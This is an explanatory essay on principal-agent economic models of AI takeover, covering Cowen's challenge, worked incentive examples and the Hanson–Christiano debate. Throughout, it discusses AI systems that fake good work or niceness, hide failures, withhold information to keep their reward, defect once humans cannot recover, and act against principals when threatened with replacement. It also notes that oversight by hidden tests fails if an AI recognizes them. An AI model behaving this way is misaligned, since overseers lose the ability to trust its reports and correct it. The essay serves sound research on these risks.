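# Formal economic models of AI takeover and what they can test

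## The request for a model, and how a principal-agent model works

Some researchers expect that highly capable AI systems with goals unlike ours will take control of the world from humanity, with catastrophic results. Most of them argue this in prose, but an economist would want a formal model that specifies the parties and what each one wants, knows and can do, and from which their behavior can be derived. The usual starting point is the principal-agent model, which describes what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own. Economists developed it to study employers and workers, or shareholders and managers, and over the past decade a number of writers have applied it to AI.

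In 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, called for a model of AI catastrophe on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's interview podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks that people who fear AI will destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too willing to expand the state's power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the takeover argument took shape, quotes his remarks on modelling. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, but that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done".

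Cowen wanted something like the models of COVID or climate change. An epidemic model divides a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and sets the rates at which they pass from one group to the next. Anyone can object to those rates, and the model's predictions can be checked against case counts. So Cowen was asking for explicit assumptions that others can dispute and predictions that data can contradict.

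### The replies

Some readers thought nobody could meet the request. One on LessWrong compared it to asking, ten million years ago, for a model, testable against data, of the claim that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate, so a forecaster would have had to tell stories about weapons that did not yet exist. *Tyler Cowen's challenge* also appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where a reader argued that any model built now would be "pretense of knowledge" because nobody knows which technical paths AI will take, whether they end in general intelligence, or what preferences such a system would start with. That reader thought formalizing almost no knowledge was worse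 than not formalizing it at all.

These replies work well against Cowen's second demand but badly against his first. The chimpanzee story already contains a model of sorts (one lineage gets better at making tools, the other does not, and the two compete for land). Writing it down would at least show which assumptions a sceptic should challenge, even though there is no earlier AI takeover to fit a curve to. The charge of pretended knowledge is strongest against a model that produces a number, such as a 10% chance of doom. It is weaker against a result of the form "if these three things hold, the AI does better by taking control", because stating it doesn't require knowing whether the three things hold.

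One LessWrong commenter offered $300 for a model of a single link in the argument, the relation between the resources an AI puts into improving itself and the capability it gains. Some self-improving loops grow explosively. In the computer game Factorio, for example, mining machines dig the ore for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover every patch of ore. A loop built around a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, also gets better at improving itself, but it makes little progress. The two loops differ in the shape of their curves, and the commenter proposed comparing candidate curves with the measured returns to scale in deep learning. The commenter also suggested that a model needs more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have taken over in 1982. This is the only reply that took up Cowen's demand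 for data, though it concerns only how capable AI might become and how fast.

Another reader built a small simulation in which alignment rises at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds the human capacity for oversight. The reader sent it to Cowen, who by the reader's account thought it was cool but not evidence. The reader agreed that it was too simple to count for much. Cowen was right, because a simulation that isn't based on data only shows what follows from its builder's assumptions about deception and oversight.

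Someone on the EA Forum pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which splits the takeover argument into premises and assigns a probability to each. The same person doubted that Cowen would like it, and that a chain of premises which must all hold suits the subject. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, published a few months after the podcast, turned Carlsmith's breakdown into software. This kind of model multiplies estimated probabilities but includes no agent making choices. An economist looks first at what the AI would gain from each option and why it would choose one over the others.

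According to Rubi Hudson, though, the people who worry about AI takeover mostly ignored Cowen. Hudson's *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* is a direct answer to him. Hudson's first reactions were that a straightforward case needs no model, that a modeller has enough freedom to reach any conclusion, and that Cowen did not seem very open to persuasion. Hudson wrote a model anyway, hoping that sceptics would then have to say which assumption they reject. It takes a textbook market and adds an AI that can kill everyone and take their goods.

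### The argument in six steps

Readers need a fixed list of assumptions to say which one they reject. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that critics have no standard argument to answer and that no single text unifies the field. The complaint is partly fair, since versions of the argument differ from author to author, but most share these basic steps.

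1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. Its goals differ from ours.
3. It gets the chance to take control.
4. Taking control pays it better than cooperating.
5. Nothing stops it.
6. The outcome is very bad for humans.

Each model in the following sections tests one or more of these steps. A model that assumes steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 and derives step 4 has tested only step 4. The steps also depend on one another. How much an AI gains by taking control depends on how far its goals are from ours, and how tempting the attempt is depends on the chance that something stops it.

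Cowen now seems to mostly accept the first step, or at least its direction. According to *AI Must We Act Now*, a Cato Institute podcast transcript, he joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures in signing a 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The disagreements that economics can help with are mostly about steps 2 to 5, especially step 4, which is a claim about incentives.

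### The principal-agent model

Suppose a company hires someone to dig for gold. The company sees whether the digger finds gold but not how hard they worked, and a lazy digger may get lucky while a diligent one finds nothing. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, and it arises after the parties have made a deal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the gold mine to introduce hidden action to computer scientists. Its example of hidden information, or adverse selection, is the sale of a used car, where the seller knows before any deal whether the car is sound and the buyer does not.

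A principal-agent problem arises only when the company and the digger differ in both what they know and what they want. If the digger wanted gold for the company as much as the company did, nobody would need to watch. If the company could see every swing of the pick, even a digger with opposite wishes would have to work or lose the wage. The theory developed around firms. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) names as the theory's classic paper a 1976 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on managers, owners and the costs that arise between them.

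The order of moves is simple. The principal offers a contract, which is a rule linking pay to what the principal can observe. The agent accepts or walks away. If the agent accepts, it chooses an action that the principal does not see. Chance and the action together produce an outcome, and the principal pays what the contract lays down for that outcome. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give the standard version, in which both sides care only about their average gain and not about risk. A contract then has to respect three conditions:

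- The participation constraint: the agent must expect at least as much from accepting as from walking away.
- The incentive constraint: the agent must do at least as well by taking the action the principal wants as by taking any other open to it.
- Limited liability: there is a floor under the agent's pay. In the simplest case the principal cannot pay less than zero, so it can withhold a reward but cannot impose a fine.

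Whatever the agent expects to gain above the minimum needed to make it accept is its agency rent.

### A worked example

Suppose a success is worth 100 to the principal and a failure is worth nothing. The chance of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if it does not. Effort costs the agent 10. Pay cannot go below zero, and the agent would get zero if it walked away.

Effort is worthwhile because it raises the expected value of the work from 40 to 80 at a cost of 10. If the principal could see the effort, it would pay the agent 10 and keep 70.

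But it sees only success or failure. A flat wage does nothing, because the agent collects it either way and saves itself the 10. So the principal pays nothing for failure and a bonus *b* for success. With effort the agent expects 0.8*b* − 10, and without effort 0.4*b*. The incentive constraint is

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which gives *b* ≥ 25. The smallest bonus that induces effort is 25, and the agent receives it eight times out of ten, so expected pay is 20. Effort costs the agent 10. The remaining 10 is rent. The principal keeps 80 − 20 = 60, which beats the 40 it would get by paying nothing and accepting no effort.

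The rent depends on the floor on pay as much as on the hidden action. If the principal could fine the agent, it could pay 15 for a success and charge 10 for a failure. The gap between the two is still 25, so the agent still makes the effort, and its expected pay is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, exactly the cost of the effort. The rent is gone, even though the action is still hidden. If the agent can lose at most 4, the principal has to pay 21 for a success to keep the gap at 25, and the rent is 6.

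The rent also leads to waste. If the value of success falls from 100 to 45, effort adds 18 to the expected value of the work and still costs only 10, so it is worth making. But the principal would have to spend 20 in bonuses to get that 18, so it pays nothing and the work is done badly.

### When outcomes say little about effort

If the chance of success is *p* with effort and *q* without, and effort costs the agent *c*, the same steps give a bonus of *c*/(*p* − *q*) and a rent of *qc*/(*p* − *q*). Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by *q* gives a rent of *c*/(*p*/*q* − 1). Besides the cost, the rent therefore depends only on the ratio *p*/*q*, which measures how much likelier success is when the agent tries. In the example the ratio is 2. As it falls towards 1, a success becomes hardly any evidence of effort, and the rent grows without limit.

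We can see this happen with the same work and the same numbers if the principal learns of success or failure from a report that is sometimes wrong, and pays the bonus whenever the report is good.

| Report is right | Smallest bonus | Expected pay | Agent's rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 90% of the time | 31.25 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 56.9 |
| 75% of the time | 50 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
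| 60% of the time | 125 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

The principal can always get 40 by paying nothing, so it would never offer the contract in the last row. If the report is right less than about 69% of the time, the principal stops trying to induce effort. At 50%, the report is no better than a coin toss, so no bonus would induce effort.

Dütting and colleagues give the general form of that last point, a 1991 result by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz. No payment rule can induce an action if some mixture of the agent's other actions produces the same pattern of outcomes at a lower cost to the agent. Pay therefore can't motivate an agent to do good work if it can fake that work perfectly with less effort. Pay also depends on what an outcome reveals about the agent's conduct, which may differ from what the outcome is worth to the principal. In one of their examples, the principal's best contract pays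 nothing for a middling outcome that the principal values, and pays only for the best outcome, because that is the stronger sign that the agent worked hard.

### Competition for the job

If many agents want a job that carries a rent of 10, the source of the rent determines whether they will bid against each other until it is gone.

In the first case, hidden information, the principal can see effort perfectly but cannot tell which agents find the work easy (a cost of 5) and which find it hard (a cost of 10). To be sure of hiring someone, it must offer 10, so an agent who finds the work easy earns a rent of 5. If two agents who find the work easy compete in an auction, the price falls to 5 and the rent disappears.

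With hidden action and a floor on pay, agents can't win the job by accepting a smaller bonus. A rival that offered to work for a bonus of 20 instead of 25 would expect 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 with effort and 0.4 × 20 = 8 without it, so it would not try if it got the job. A principal who works this out would reject the offer. The rent disappears only if agents can bid in some other way, most simply by paying for the job in advance. They would bid that fee up to 10. An agent that pays 10 and then earns 25 or nothing ends up with 15 after a success and −10 after a failure, as under the contract with fines. Competition among agents can therefore remove the rent entirely, provided that they have enough money to cover the loss.

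Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree (2020) study buyers who auction off a project and then cannot observe the winner's effort. Competition reduces the rent of efficient firms but worsens the hidden-action problem, since a firm may bid low to win and then cut back on effort, so the buyer may do best to limit the number of bidders. McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, had earlier modeled agents competing for a contract and found that, in a broad range of circumstances, the best contract gives the agent a fixed share of the outcome, with a larger share for an abler agent. Whether competition eliminates agents' rents also came up in the comments on *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. One reader expected bidding to eliminate them all, and the reply was that this would require near-perfect competition, whose conditions practically never hold.

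### From diggers to AI systems

Much of this applies readily to AI. Rauba and colleagues argue that the principal's lack of information is built into systems where one AI program assigns tasks to others, because each program works from its own limited window of text, which its supervisor does not see. Nobody can read a network's intentions from its parameters, and its explanation for a decision may not match the computation behind it. They add evidence from experiments in which models, faced with a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement, acted against the people they worked for. The interests of principal and agent can therefore also diverge, at least in simulated settings.

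Pay is harder to translate. Dütting and colleagues note that users now mostly buy AI by subscription or by the amount of text, and suggest paying an AI marketing agent by results instead. But the payment would go to the company that runs the model, and the model has no use for money unless its training has given it one. In a formal model of takeover, "pay" therefore has to stand for whatever the AI pursues, so a modeller who writes down a payoff for the AI is already making a claim about step 2. Kolt also doubts the other standard remedies, monitoring and enforcement, which may work poorly on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

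The last stage of the contract, in which the principal pays what it promised and the agent keeps to the deal, also assumes that a court or other outside power can hold both of them to it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from the case where an AI is so strong that no third party can. The basic model also has no room for step 4. The worst thing the agent can do in it is nothing, which leaves the principal with 40 instead of 60. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took comfort from the fact that such losses are typically modest even when the agents are perfectly rational. To study takeover, a modeller has to add an action that ends the principal's power over the agent.

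Several economists have since built such a model or something close to it, so Cowen's complaint that no model exists is out of date. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI that can divert productive capacity to its own ends. It cites one paper that treats AI as self-propagating software under natural selection and another on whether alignment with human welfare survives among many interacting agents.

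The bonus example shows what such models can do. The rent of 10 follows from the two chances, the cost and the floor on pay, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of those inputs. The algebra cannot establish whether a real agent's chances are 0.8 and 0.4. In the same way, a model of takeover can show that some set of assumptions makes taking control the AI's best choice, or that it does so only with a further assumption that the prose version left out. People have to study the AI systems that companies build to find out whether those systems will meet the assumptions.

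## Hanson's argument from agency rents, and the replies

The debate over what principal-agent models imply for AI began in 2019, before anyone had built such a model that included a takeover. Robin Hanson of George Mason University argued that economists had studied agents for decades and found nothing to suggest that smarter agents ruin the people they work for. The replies showed that economists had hardly ever modeled an agent smarter than its principal.

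### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Hanson was answering Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described two failures that would happen more slowly than the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He thought that picture was probably wrong.

One of Christiano's scenarios comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between progress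 on measurable goals and progress on the rest. People give AI systems proxies for what they want, and over time the proxies diverge from what they want. Law enforcement would begin by reducing complaints and raising the public's sense of security, and would end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People would fix the proxies for a while, until that also became too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

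The other failure arises because training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence would score well, since doing its job well is a good way to gain influence. Screening for systems that seem nice may only teach influence-seeking systems to seem nice. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worried that a wide variety of goals give a system reason to seek influence, but he was somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they were sophisticated enough to fake them.

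These systems would make themselves useful for as long as people could recover from their failure. Their incentives would change once people depended on so much automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a collapse. It might also happen quietly, with military leaders finding that an order was ignored.

That last stage describes an incentive constraint in words. Cooperation benefits the AI only while humans can still take its influence away. But Christiano attached no payoffs or probabilities to it, so a critic had to decide what kind of model he had in mind, and Hanson took it to be an agency problem.

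### Hanson's objection

Hanson had argued for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a single obscure AI might improve itself and take over the world in a weekend. Hanson replied that innovation has historically come in small steps spread over many industries. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he drew on the research on agency to argue against Christiano's slower scenario.

Hanson began by arguing that if people do twice as much and get about twice the value from it, they should lose about twice as much through imperfect delegation, and agents should collect about twice the rent. The bonus model behaves this way. In the worked example, the agent's rent was 10 and the principal kept 60. If both the value of success and the cost of effort double, the rent is 20 and the principal keeps 120. In Christiano's story, as Hanson read it, rents and losses grow so much faster than the gains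 that abler AI leaves people worse off, and catastrophically so. Hanson knew of no support for that in the academic work on agency.

Economists have found many things that make delegation harder. Hanson's list includes hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, dislike of risk, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate, but not intelligence. He wrote that economists typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, which he took to mean infinitely smart, and typically still find modest rents.

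Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child does worse on average by hiring cleverer advisers, and even less obvious that the child does as badly as possible when the advisers are as clever as possible. He suspected the opposite. Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers containing the phrase "principal-agent". AI might still be special in a way that makes Christiano right, but Hanson thought anyone who believes it differs radically from other principal-agent cases should have to argue for it.

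Hanson also thought that even severe agency problems would not justify working on them so long before anyone knew the details. He made the same argument in an interview with the research group AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, saying that people will know more later and that money spent now can't be spent then. At the time he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. This part of his case has held up least well, given the 2026 statement on radically more powerful AI that Cowen signed.

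### Skill at the work and skill at hiding

Christiano replied in the comments under Hanson's post that the principal is also infinitely smart in the standard models. Without that assumption, he argued, the gap in intelligence acts like a gap in information, and most researchers in the area would model it that way. Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause trouble, such as an agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of those kinds.

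In the bonus model, Hanson is right about ability that makes the work easier. Suppose the abler agent finds the work half as hard, so that effort costs it 5 instead of 10. The principal can then induce effort with a bonus of 12.5 instead of 25, the agent's rent falls from 10 to 5, and the principal keeps 70.

Suppose instead that effort still costs 10, but the agent can pass off a third of its failures as successes. It would collect the bonus 60% of the time without effort and about 87% of the time with effort. The bonus has to rise to 37.5 to make effort worthwhile, which gives the agent a rent of 22.5 and leaves the principal 47.5. If the agent can disguise more than about 44% of its failures, the principal does better to offer no bonus and accept 40, the value of careless work.

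Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the rent, depending on whether the agent has become better at the task or better at faking it. Christiano's worry about proxies concerns faking. Even so, losses in the model are modest, as Hanson claims, because the principal never ends up with less than 40. A commenter on Hanson's post explained that a rational principal always does at least as well as it would by handing over no control, so a model with a rational principal cannot show delegation making humans worse off. That result comes from the assumption that the principal understands the bargain.

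### Where Christiano located the loss

Christiano mainly replied that he had not made the claim Hanson attacked. He expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents. He told Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who wrote *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), that these rents make AI systems collectively richer, so humans, previously the only superpower, gain a competitor. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. Humans would probably be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future and might then lose a war or a race for resources.

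Agents don't need large rents to accumulate more than principals. In the bonus model, this happens if agents save all their rents and principals save less than a sixth of what they keep. The contract still works as intended, and the principals are better off every year than they would have been without the agents. This assumes that the AI can own what it earns and carry it from one year to the next, which the agency model doesn't show.

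Hanson was not satisfied. He had said in his post that AIs might earn, save and eventually own most capital, but he called this a well-known concern and thought Christiano was describing a newer one. He insisted that Christiano's text is about measured goals replacing real ones and systems quietly manipulating people, which are agency failures. Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading had been reasonable. They also passed on an objection from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, that people have relied on ever more proxies since the industrial revolution and optimized them ever harder, yet life has got better.

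Hanson and Christiano also disagreed about values. In an older post, Hanson had compared humans in an age of robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. He thought that in a vast, rich universe, humans' retirement income would buy "a comfortable if not central place". Christiano thought property rights, especially in space, were too weak to rely on, and he also minded losing the central place. Agency theory can't settle this disagreement, because someone who shares Hanson's preferences can accept all of Christiano's predictions, short of war, without calling the result a catastrophe.

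It does bear on one step in Christiano's story. Hanson and Christiano agreed that most of the wealth AI creates could go to whoever owns the AI, just as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. They also agreed that rent is the part the AI would keep. If rents were close to zero, AI systems would have little to accumulate.

### Armstrong and the deposed kings

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, discussed Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). He recalled Edward V of England, who was also twelve when his protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers.

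Armstrong argued that economists don't find such disasters because they study agents inside working institutions, where someone punishes behavior that becomes too egregious. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that could stop an AI from abusing its position. Armstrong doubted that we could count on them but left the question open.

Armstrong's examples of deposed child rulers are weaker evidence than they seem. A commenter pointed out that they are a selected sample, and that comparing how often child rulers and adult rulers fell would be more informative. If advisers deposed both at the same rate, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser would seem not to matter much. Nobody in the exchange supplied that comparison. Armstrong answered that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and that he meant being deposed as an example of an agency problem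 that economists seldom if ever list. Hanson similarly argued that a few betrayals hardly show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter.

He was right that this outcome is missing, since the agent in the bonus model has no option like Richard III's. A modeler can add one, as some economists have done in models of able subordinates who may turn disloyal. But the result then depends on what the subordinate gains by rebelling and on the chance of being stopped, and Hanson's argument includes neither.

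Christiano answered the example differently. He argued that the child suffers when the king next door hires much smarter advisers, because the child must then hand more and more decisions to their own advisers to keep up. Hanson thought this argument also needed a model, one in which both rivals end up worse off because the pool of agents they hire from has improved.

### The search for models with a weaker principal

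In the same comments, Hanson said that economists had some models of boundedly rational principals with perfectly rational agents, and that "those models don't display huge added agency rents". This was a much stronger claim than his general point about rational agents, because it covers the situation people expect with advanced AI. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent contributor to LessWrong, asked him which models he meant. Hanson sent a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". Pressed again, he sent a narrower search and three papers. Each of the three had either a boundedly rational agent with a fully rational principal, or the same limits on both.

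Carlier and Davidson also did what they called extensive searching, including conversations with several contract theorists, and found two papers in which the principal is the less rational party. In one of them, either side can be the limited one. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that theorists could easily limit the principal but mostly hadn't, because their questions didn't call for it. Work on exploitative contracts, for example, deals with a capable firm and a customer who makes mistakes. Carlier and Davidson did not describe how they searched, as a LessWrong editor complained, so two is a rough count, though Hanson, who had the most reason to name a third paper, did not name one.

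They also found that results seldom carry over from one setting to another. *Contract Theory*, a standard textbook, says that very few general results exist about the form of the best contract, and that applied work gets precise answers by assuming more about the particular case. We therefore shouldn't expect a single answer to how large AI rents will be. If AI agents take on more complex and opaque tasks, they will be harder to monitor, which pushes rents up. But copying an AI is much easier than training another worker, and a principal with many near-identical agents can make them compete, which pushes rents down.

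Like Armstrong, Carlier and Davidson noted that almost all these models assume enforceable contracts. They thought this assumption was reasonable while AIs are about as smart as people, or when powerful AIs enforce the contracts. They added that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AIs, they would quickly notice and stop using the AIs, so contracts are probably enforceable wherever people do use AIs.

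That last argument is weak. A reader replied that it assumes some trial and error, which people don't get if an AI behaves well until it no longer has to. Early losses might also be small enough that people carry on despite them. In Christiano's story, enforcement works until the moment it fails, so the principals can learn little from its past record.

Others doubted that enforcement matters. They argued that the "contract" with an AI is a metaphor for the goals its developers give it, and that an AI will keep to its own goals without any court. But this works only if developers can give the AI exactly the goals they want, in which case there is no agency problem. Otherwise the AI's goals differ from theirs, and something outside the AI has to make it do the task.

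Carlier and Davidson also considered Yudkowsky's fear that an AI would harm people through an action its principal never thought of. They expected little insight from models of such unawareness, because the harm follows almost directly from assuming that the principal overlooked the action.

### Hanson on the burden of proof

Hanson objected that Carlier and Davidson had misdescribed him as taking the research to be strong evidence against very high rents. He said he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. He also said he had seen thousands of critiques complaining that economic theory rests on unproven assumptions and that its conclusions are sensitive to them, and that such a critique works equally well against any theory in any field. On unawareness, he pointed out that real principals overlook things all the time, and that economists would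 have had every reason to include this if their models had failed without it. He also rejected the objection that the models' results follow quickly from their assumptions, since the same is true of supply and demand.

The complaint about generic criticism is fair against people who reject agency theory wholesale, but it doesn't apply to Carlier and Davidson, who thought new agency models could help estimate AI rents. They objected to drawing conclusions about a weak principal, or an unenforceable contract, from models that include neither.

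Hanson is right that ordinary agency problems give no reason to expect an apocalypse, so someone who predicts one needs to explain what is different. The pessimists proposed two differences, a principal who can't follow what the agent is doing and an agent whom nobody can punish. Existing models include neither, so the modest rents in them aren't evidence against takeover. Hanson's claim that economists have not found smarter agents to be worse is true, but as one reader of Armstrong's post observed, it would also be true if nobody had modeled the question. The models aren't evidence for takeover either, because they can't show an agent gaining by a revolt that isn't among its options.

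Hanson's better arguments came later and rest on facts about AI companies. In comments on LessWrong, listed under *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, he argued that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. He could believe that AIs would become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. He also noted that, in the usual comparison with horses, humans weren't built by horses or put to work in a horse society. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that humans are as bad at coordinating, compared with AIs, as horses were compared with humans, and that building the AIs helps people only if they use that advantage to align or limit them. Hanson's 2019 list of things that make delegation harder already included ease of coordination among agents, so if copies of one model cooperate more easily than human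 employees, agency problems should be worse by his own account.

### Why imperfect monitoring isn't enough

Wei Dai also asked Carlier and Davidson for a source for their original claim that agents *will* get some rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai pointed to a lecture with a model that has both features and no rent, in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could". When Wei Dai asked again why imperfect monitoring should lead to rents, the answer was that a principal who saw everything could write a penalty for shirking into the contract. That explains why perfect monitoring removes the rent, but not why imperfect monitoring creates one, since a principal who sees only results can still punish bad ones.

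As with the fines in the worked example, the agent's rent depends on how hard the principal can punish. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) separates two sources of friction in models of hidden effort, the agent's dislike of risk and limited liability. An agent who dislikes risk but can pay fines wants compensation for the chance of being fined through bad luck despite honest work. That makes delegation more expensive for the principal, but the agent only breaks even. Only limited liability leaves the agent a rent, so Wei Dai's doubt was justified.

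It isn't clear which case fits AI. A system that owns nothing can't pay a fine, which suggests high rents. But its developer can retrain it or shut it down, and if the system cares about either, it has a lot to lose, so the developer can lower its rent. Carlier and Davidson noted that some AI systems are switched off after each task and so couldn't carry rents from one task to the next. So for AI systems to build up influence as Christiano describes, they must hold something their owners can't take back. Owners strong enough to enforce any contract could probably prevent that too.

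Better monitoring also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) computes contracts in which the principal can pay to inspect the agent's work more closely. The agent's rent falls towards zero as inspection becomes more informative, and the principal has to weigh the savings in rent against the cost of inspection.

### Models built since 2020

Theorists have since written models in which the agent is aware of more than the principal and decides what to reveal, and *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) lists several. In one, Francetich and Schipper's *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal who has never thought of the most efficient kind of agent doesn't learn of it from the agents. These principals still reason perfectly about whatever they have thought of, so the models describe an ignorant principal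 better than one who reasons poorly.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) comes closer to the case that Hanson and his critics argued about. A designer decides which patients should get a risky treatment, gaining 1 point for each treated patient who needs it and losing 1 point for each who doesn't. The designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment but not which ones, so without more information would treat nobody. An AI knows who needs it, and acts either to help the designer or to do as much harm as possible. The designer can't tell which, and can only choose which facts about the patients the AI may use.

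Suppose the AI may use a trait that 40% of patients have, and that exactly those patients need treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the designer scores 0.4 per patient on average. A hostile AI reports that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer then treats the 60% without the trait, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

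The designer defends against a hostile AI by letting it influence fewer patients. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI may use only a trait that picks out 1% of them, a hostile AI can get at most that 1% wrongly treated, but a helpful AI can't improve treatment for anyone else either. Hanson could cite this result, since the agent is as clever and as hostile as possible and the principal still chooses how much to risk. But the AI in this model can only write a report, and the designer decides what to do with it.

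Fudenberg and Liang say that economic theorists have "only recently started" to study misaligned AI. They describe a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues in which the principal mixes tests with real tasks, and the AI has imperfect recall and can't tell the two apart. With enough tests, the principal does as well as if there were no misalignment, because misaligned systems either slip up or behave well to avoid being caught. This result would not hold if the AI could recognize a test.

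In *Of Models and Tin-Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task that set their principal's interests against someone else's, and both models overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded with more nuance to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Results from two models, both now years out of date, can't show how agency problems change with capability. Researchers could run the same comparison on a long series of models, which would test Hanson's claim about smarter agents more directly than another search of the literature.

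Two gaps remain. Classic models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI. And according to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), existing contract models for AI cover a single transaction or service and leave out continuing relationships in which an agent builds a reputation. The loss Christiano describes comes from rents that accumulate over many transactions, so a model of one transaction can measure the rent but can't show what the AI later does with it.

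## When the principal's instructions leave something out

The second step of the takeover argument is that the AI's goals differ from ours. Most models simply give the agent different goals, such as the dislike of effort in the bonus example. But people decide what to train an AI for, so anyone who applies such a model to AI should explain where the difference comes from and how much damage it can do. The most common explanation is that nobody can write down everything they care about.

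Economists know this problem from contracts. In theory, an employer could write a complete contingent contract, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. If it were enforced, the worker would always do what the employer wanted. Real contracts have gaps, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the reward functions we give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. People can't foresee every case, careful drafting takes effort, and some terms are impossible to check. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. A party may also keep quiet about a gap that benefits it, and an AI that expected people to rewrite its reward could withhold information to keep the old one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) draws the same parallel and adds that although AI agents are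 optimizers, we can't be sure what they are optimizing.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI differs from a human employee because the employee has wishes before taking the job, whereas an AI has no values until somebody programs them. On this view, any conflict between an AI and its principal comes from an incomplete or wrong objective. But training can also produce goals that nobody specified. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat an AI's preferences as an opaque by-product of training. Better instructions would help with incomplete or wrong objectives, but not necessarily with goals that arise in training.

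In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and after its training somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same pay deal walks around the vase, because the mover might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Courts, customs and conscience add unwritten terms to the mover's contract.

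Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI that can predict what a community would condemn and that gives condemnation negative weight in its decisions. They consider a list of norms as impossible to write as a complete contract. For a robot carrying boxes, a vase in its path may not matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, but it may matter a great deal if the vase is sacred. Language models have learned a lot from human writing about what people condemn, but an AI could predict condemnation without giving it any weight, as a con artist does. People would then have to rely on outside penalties, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit are hard to transfer to AI.

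### A proxy that lists only some of what matters

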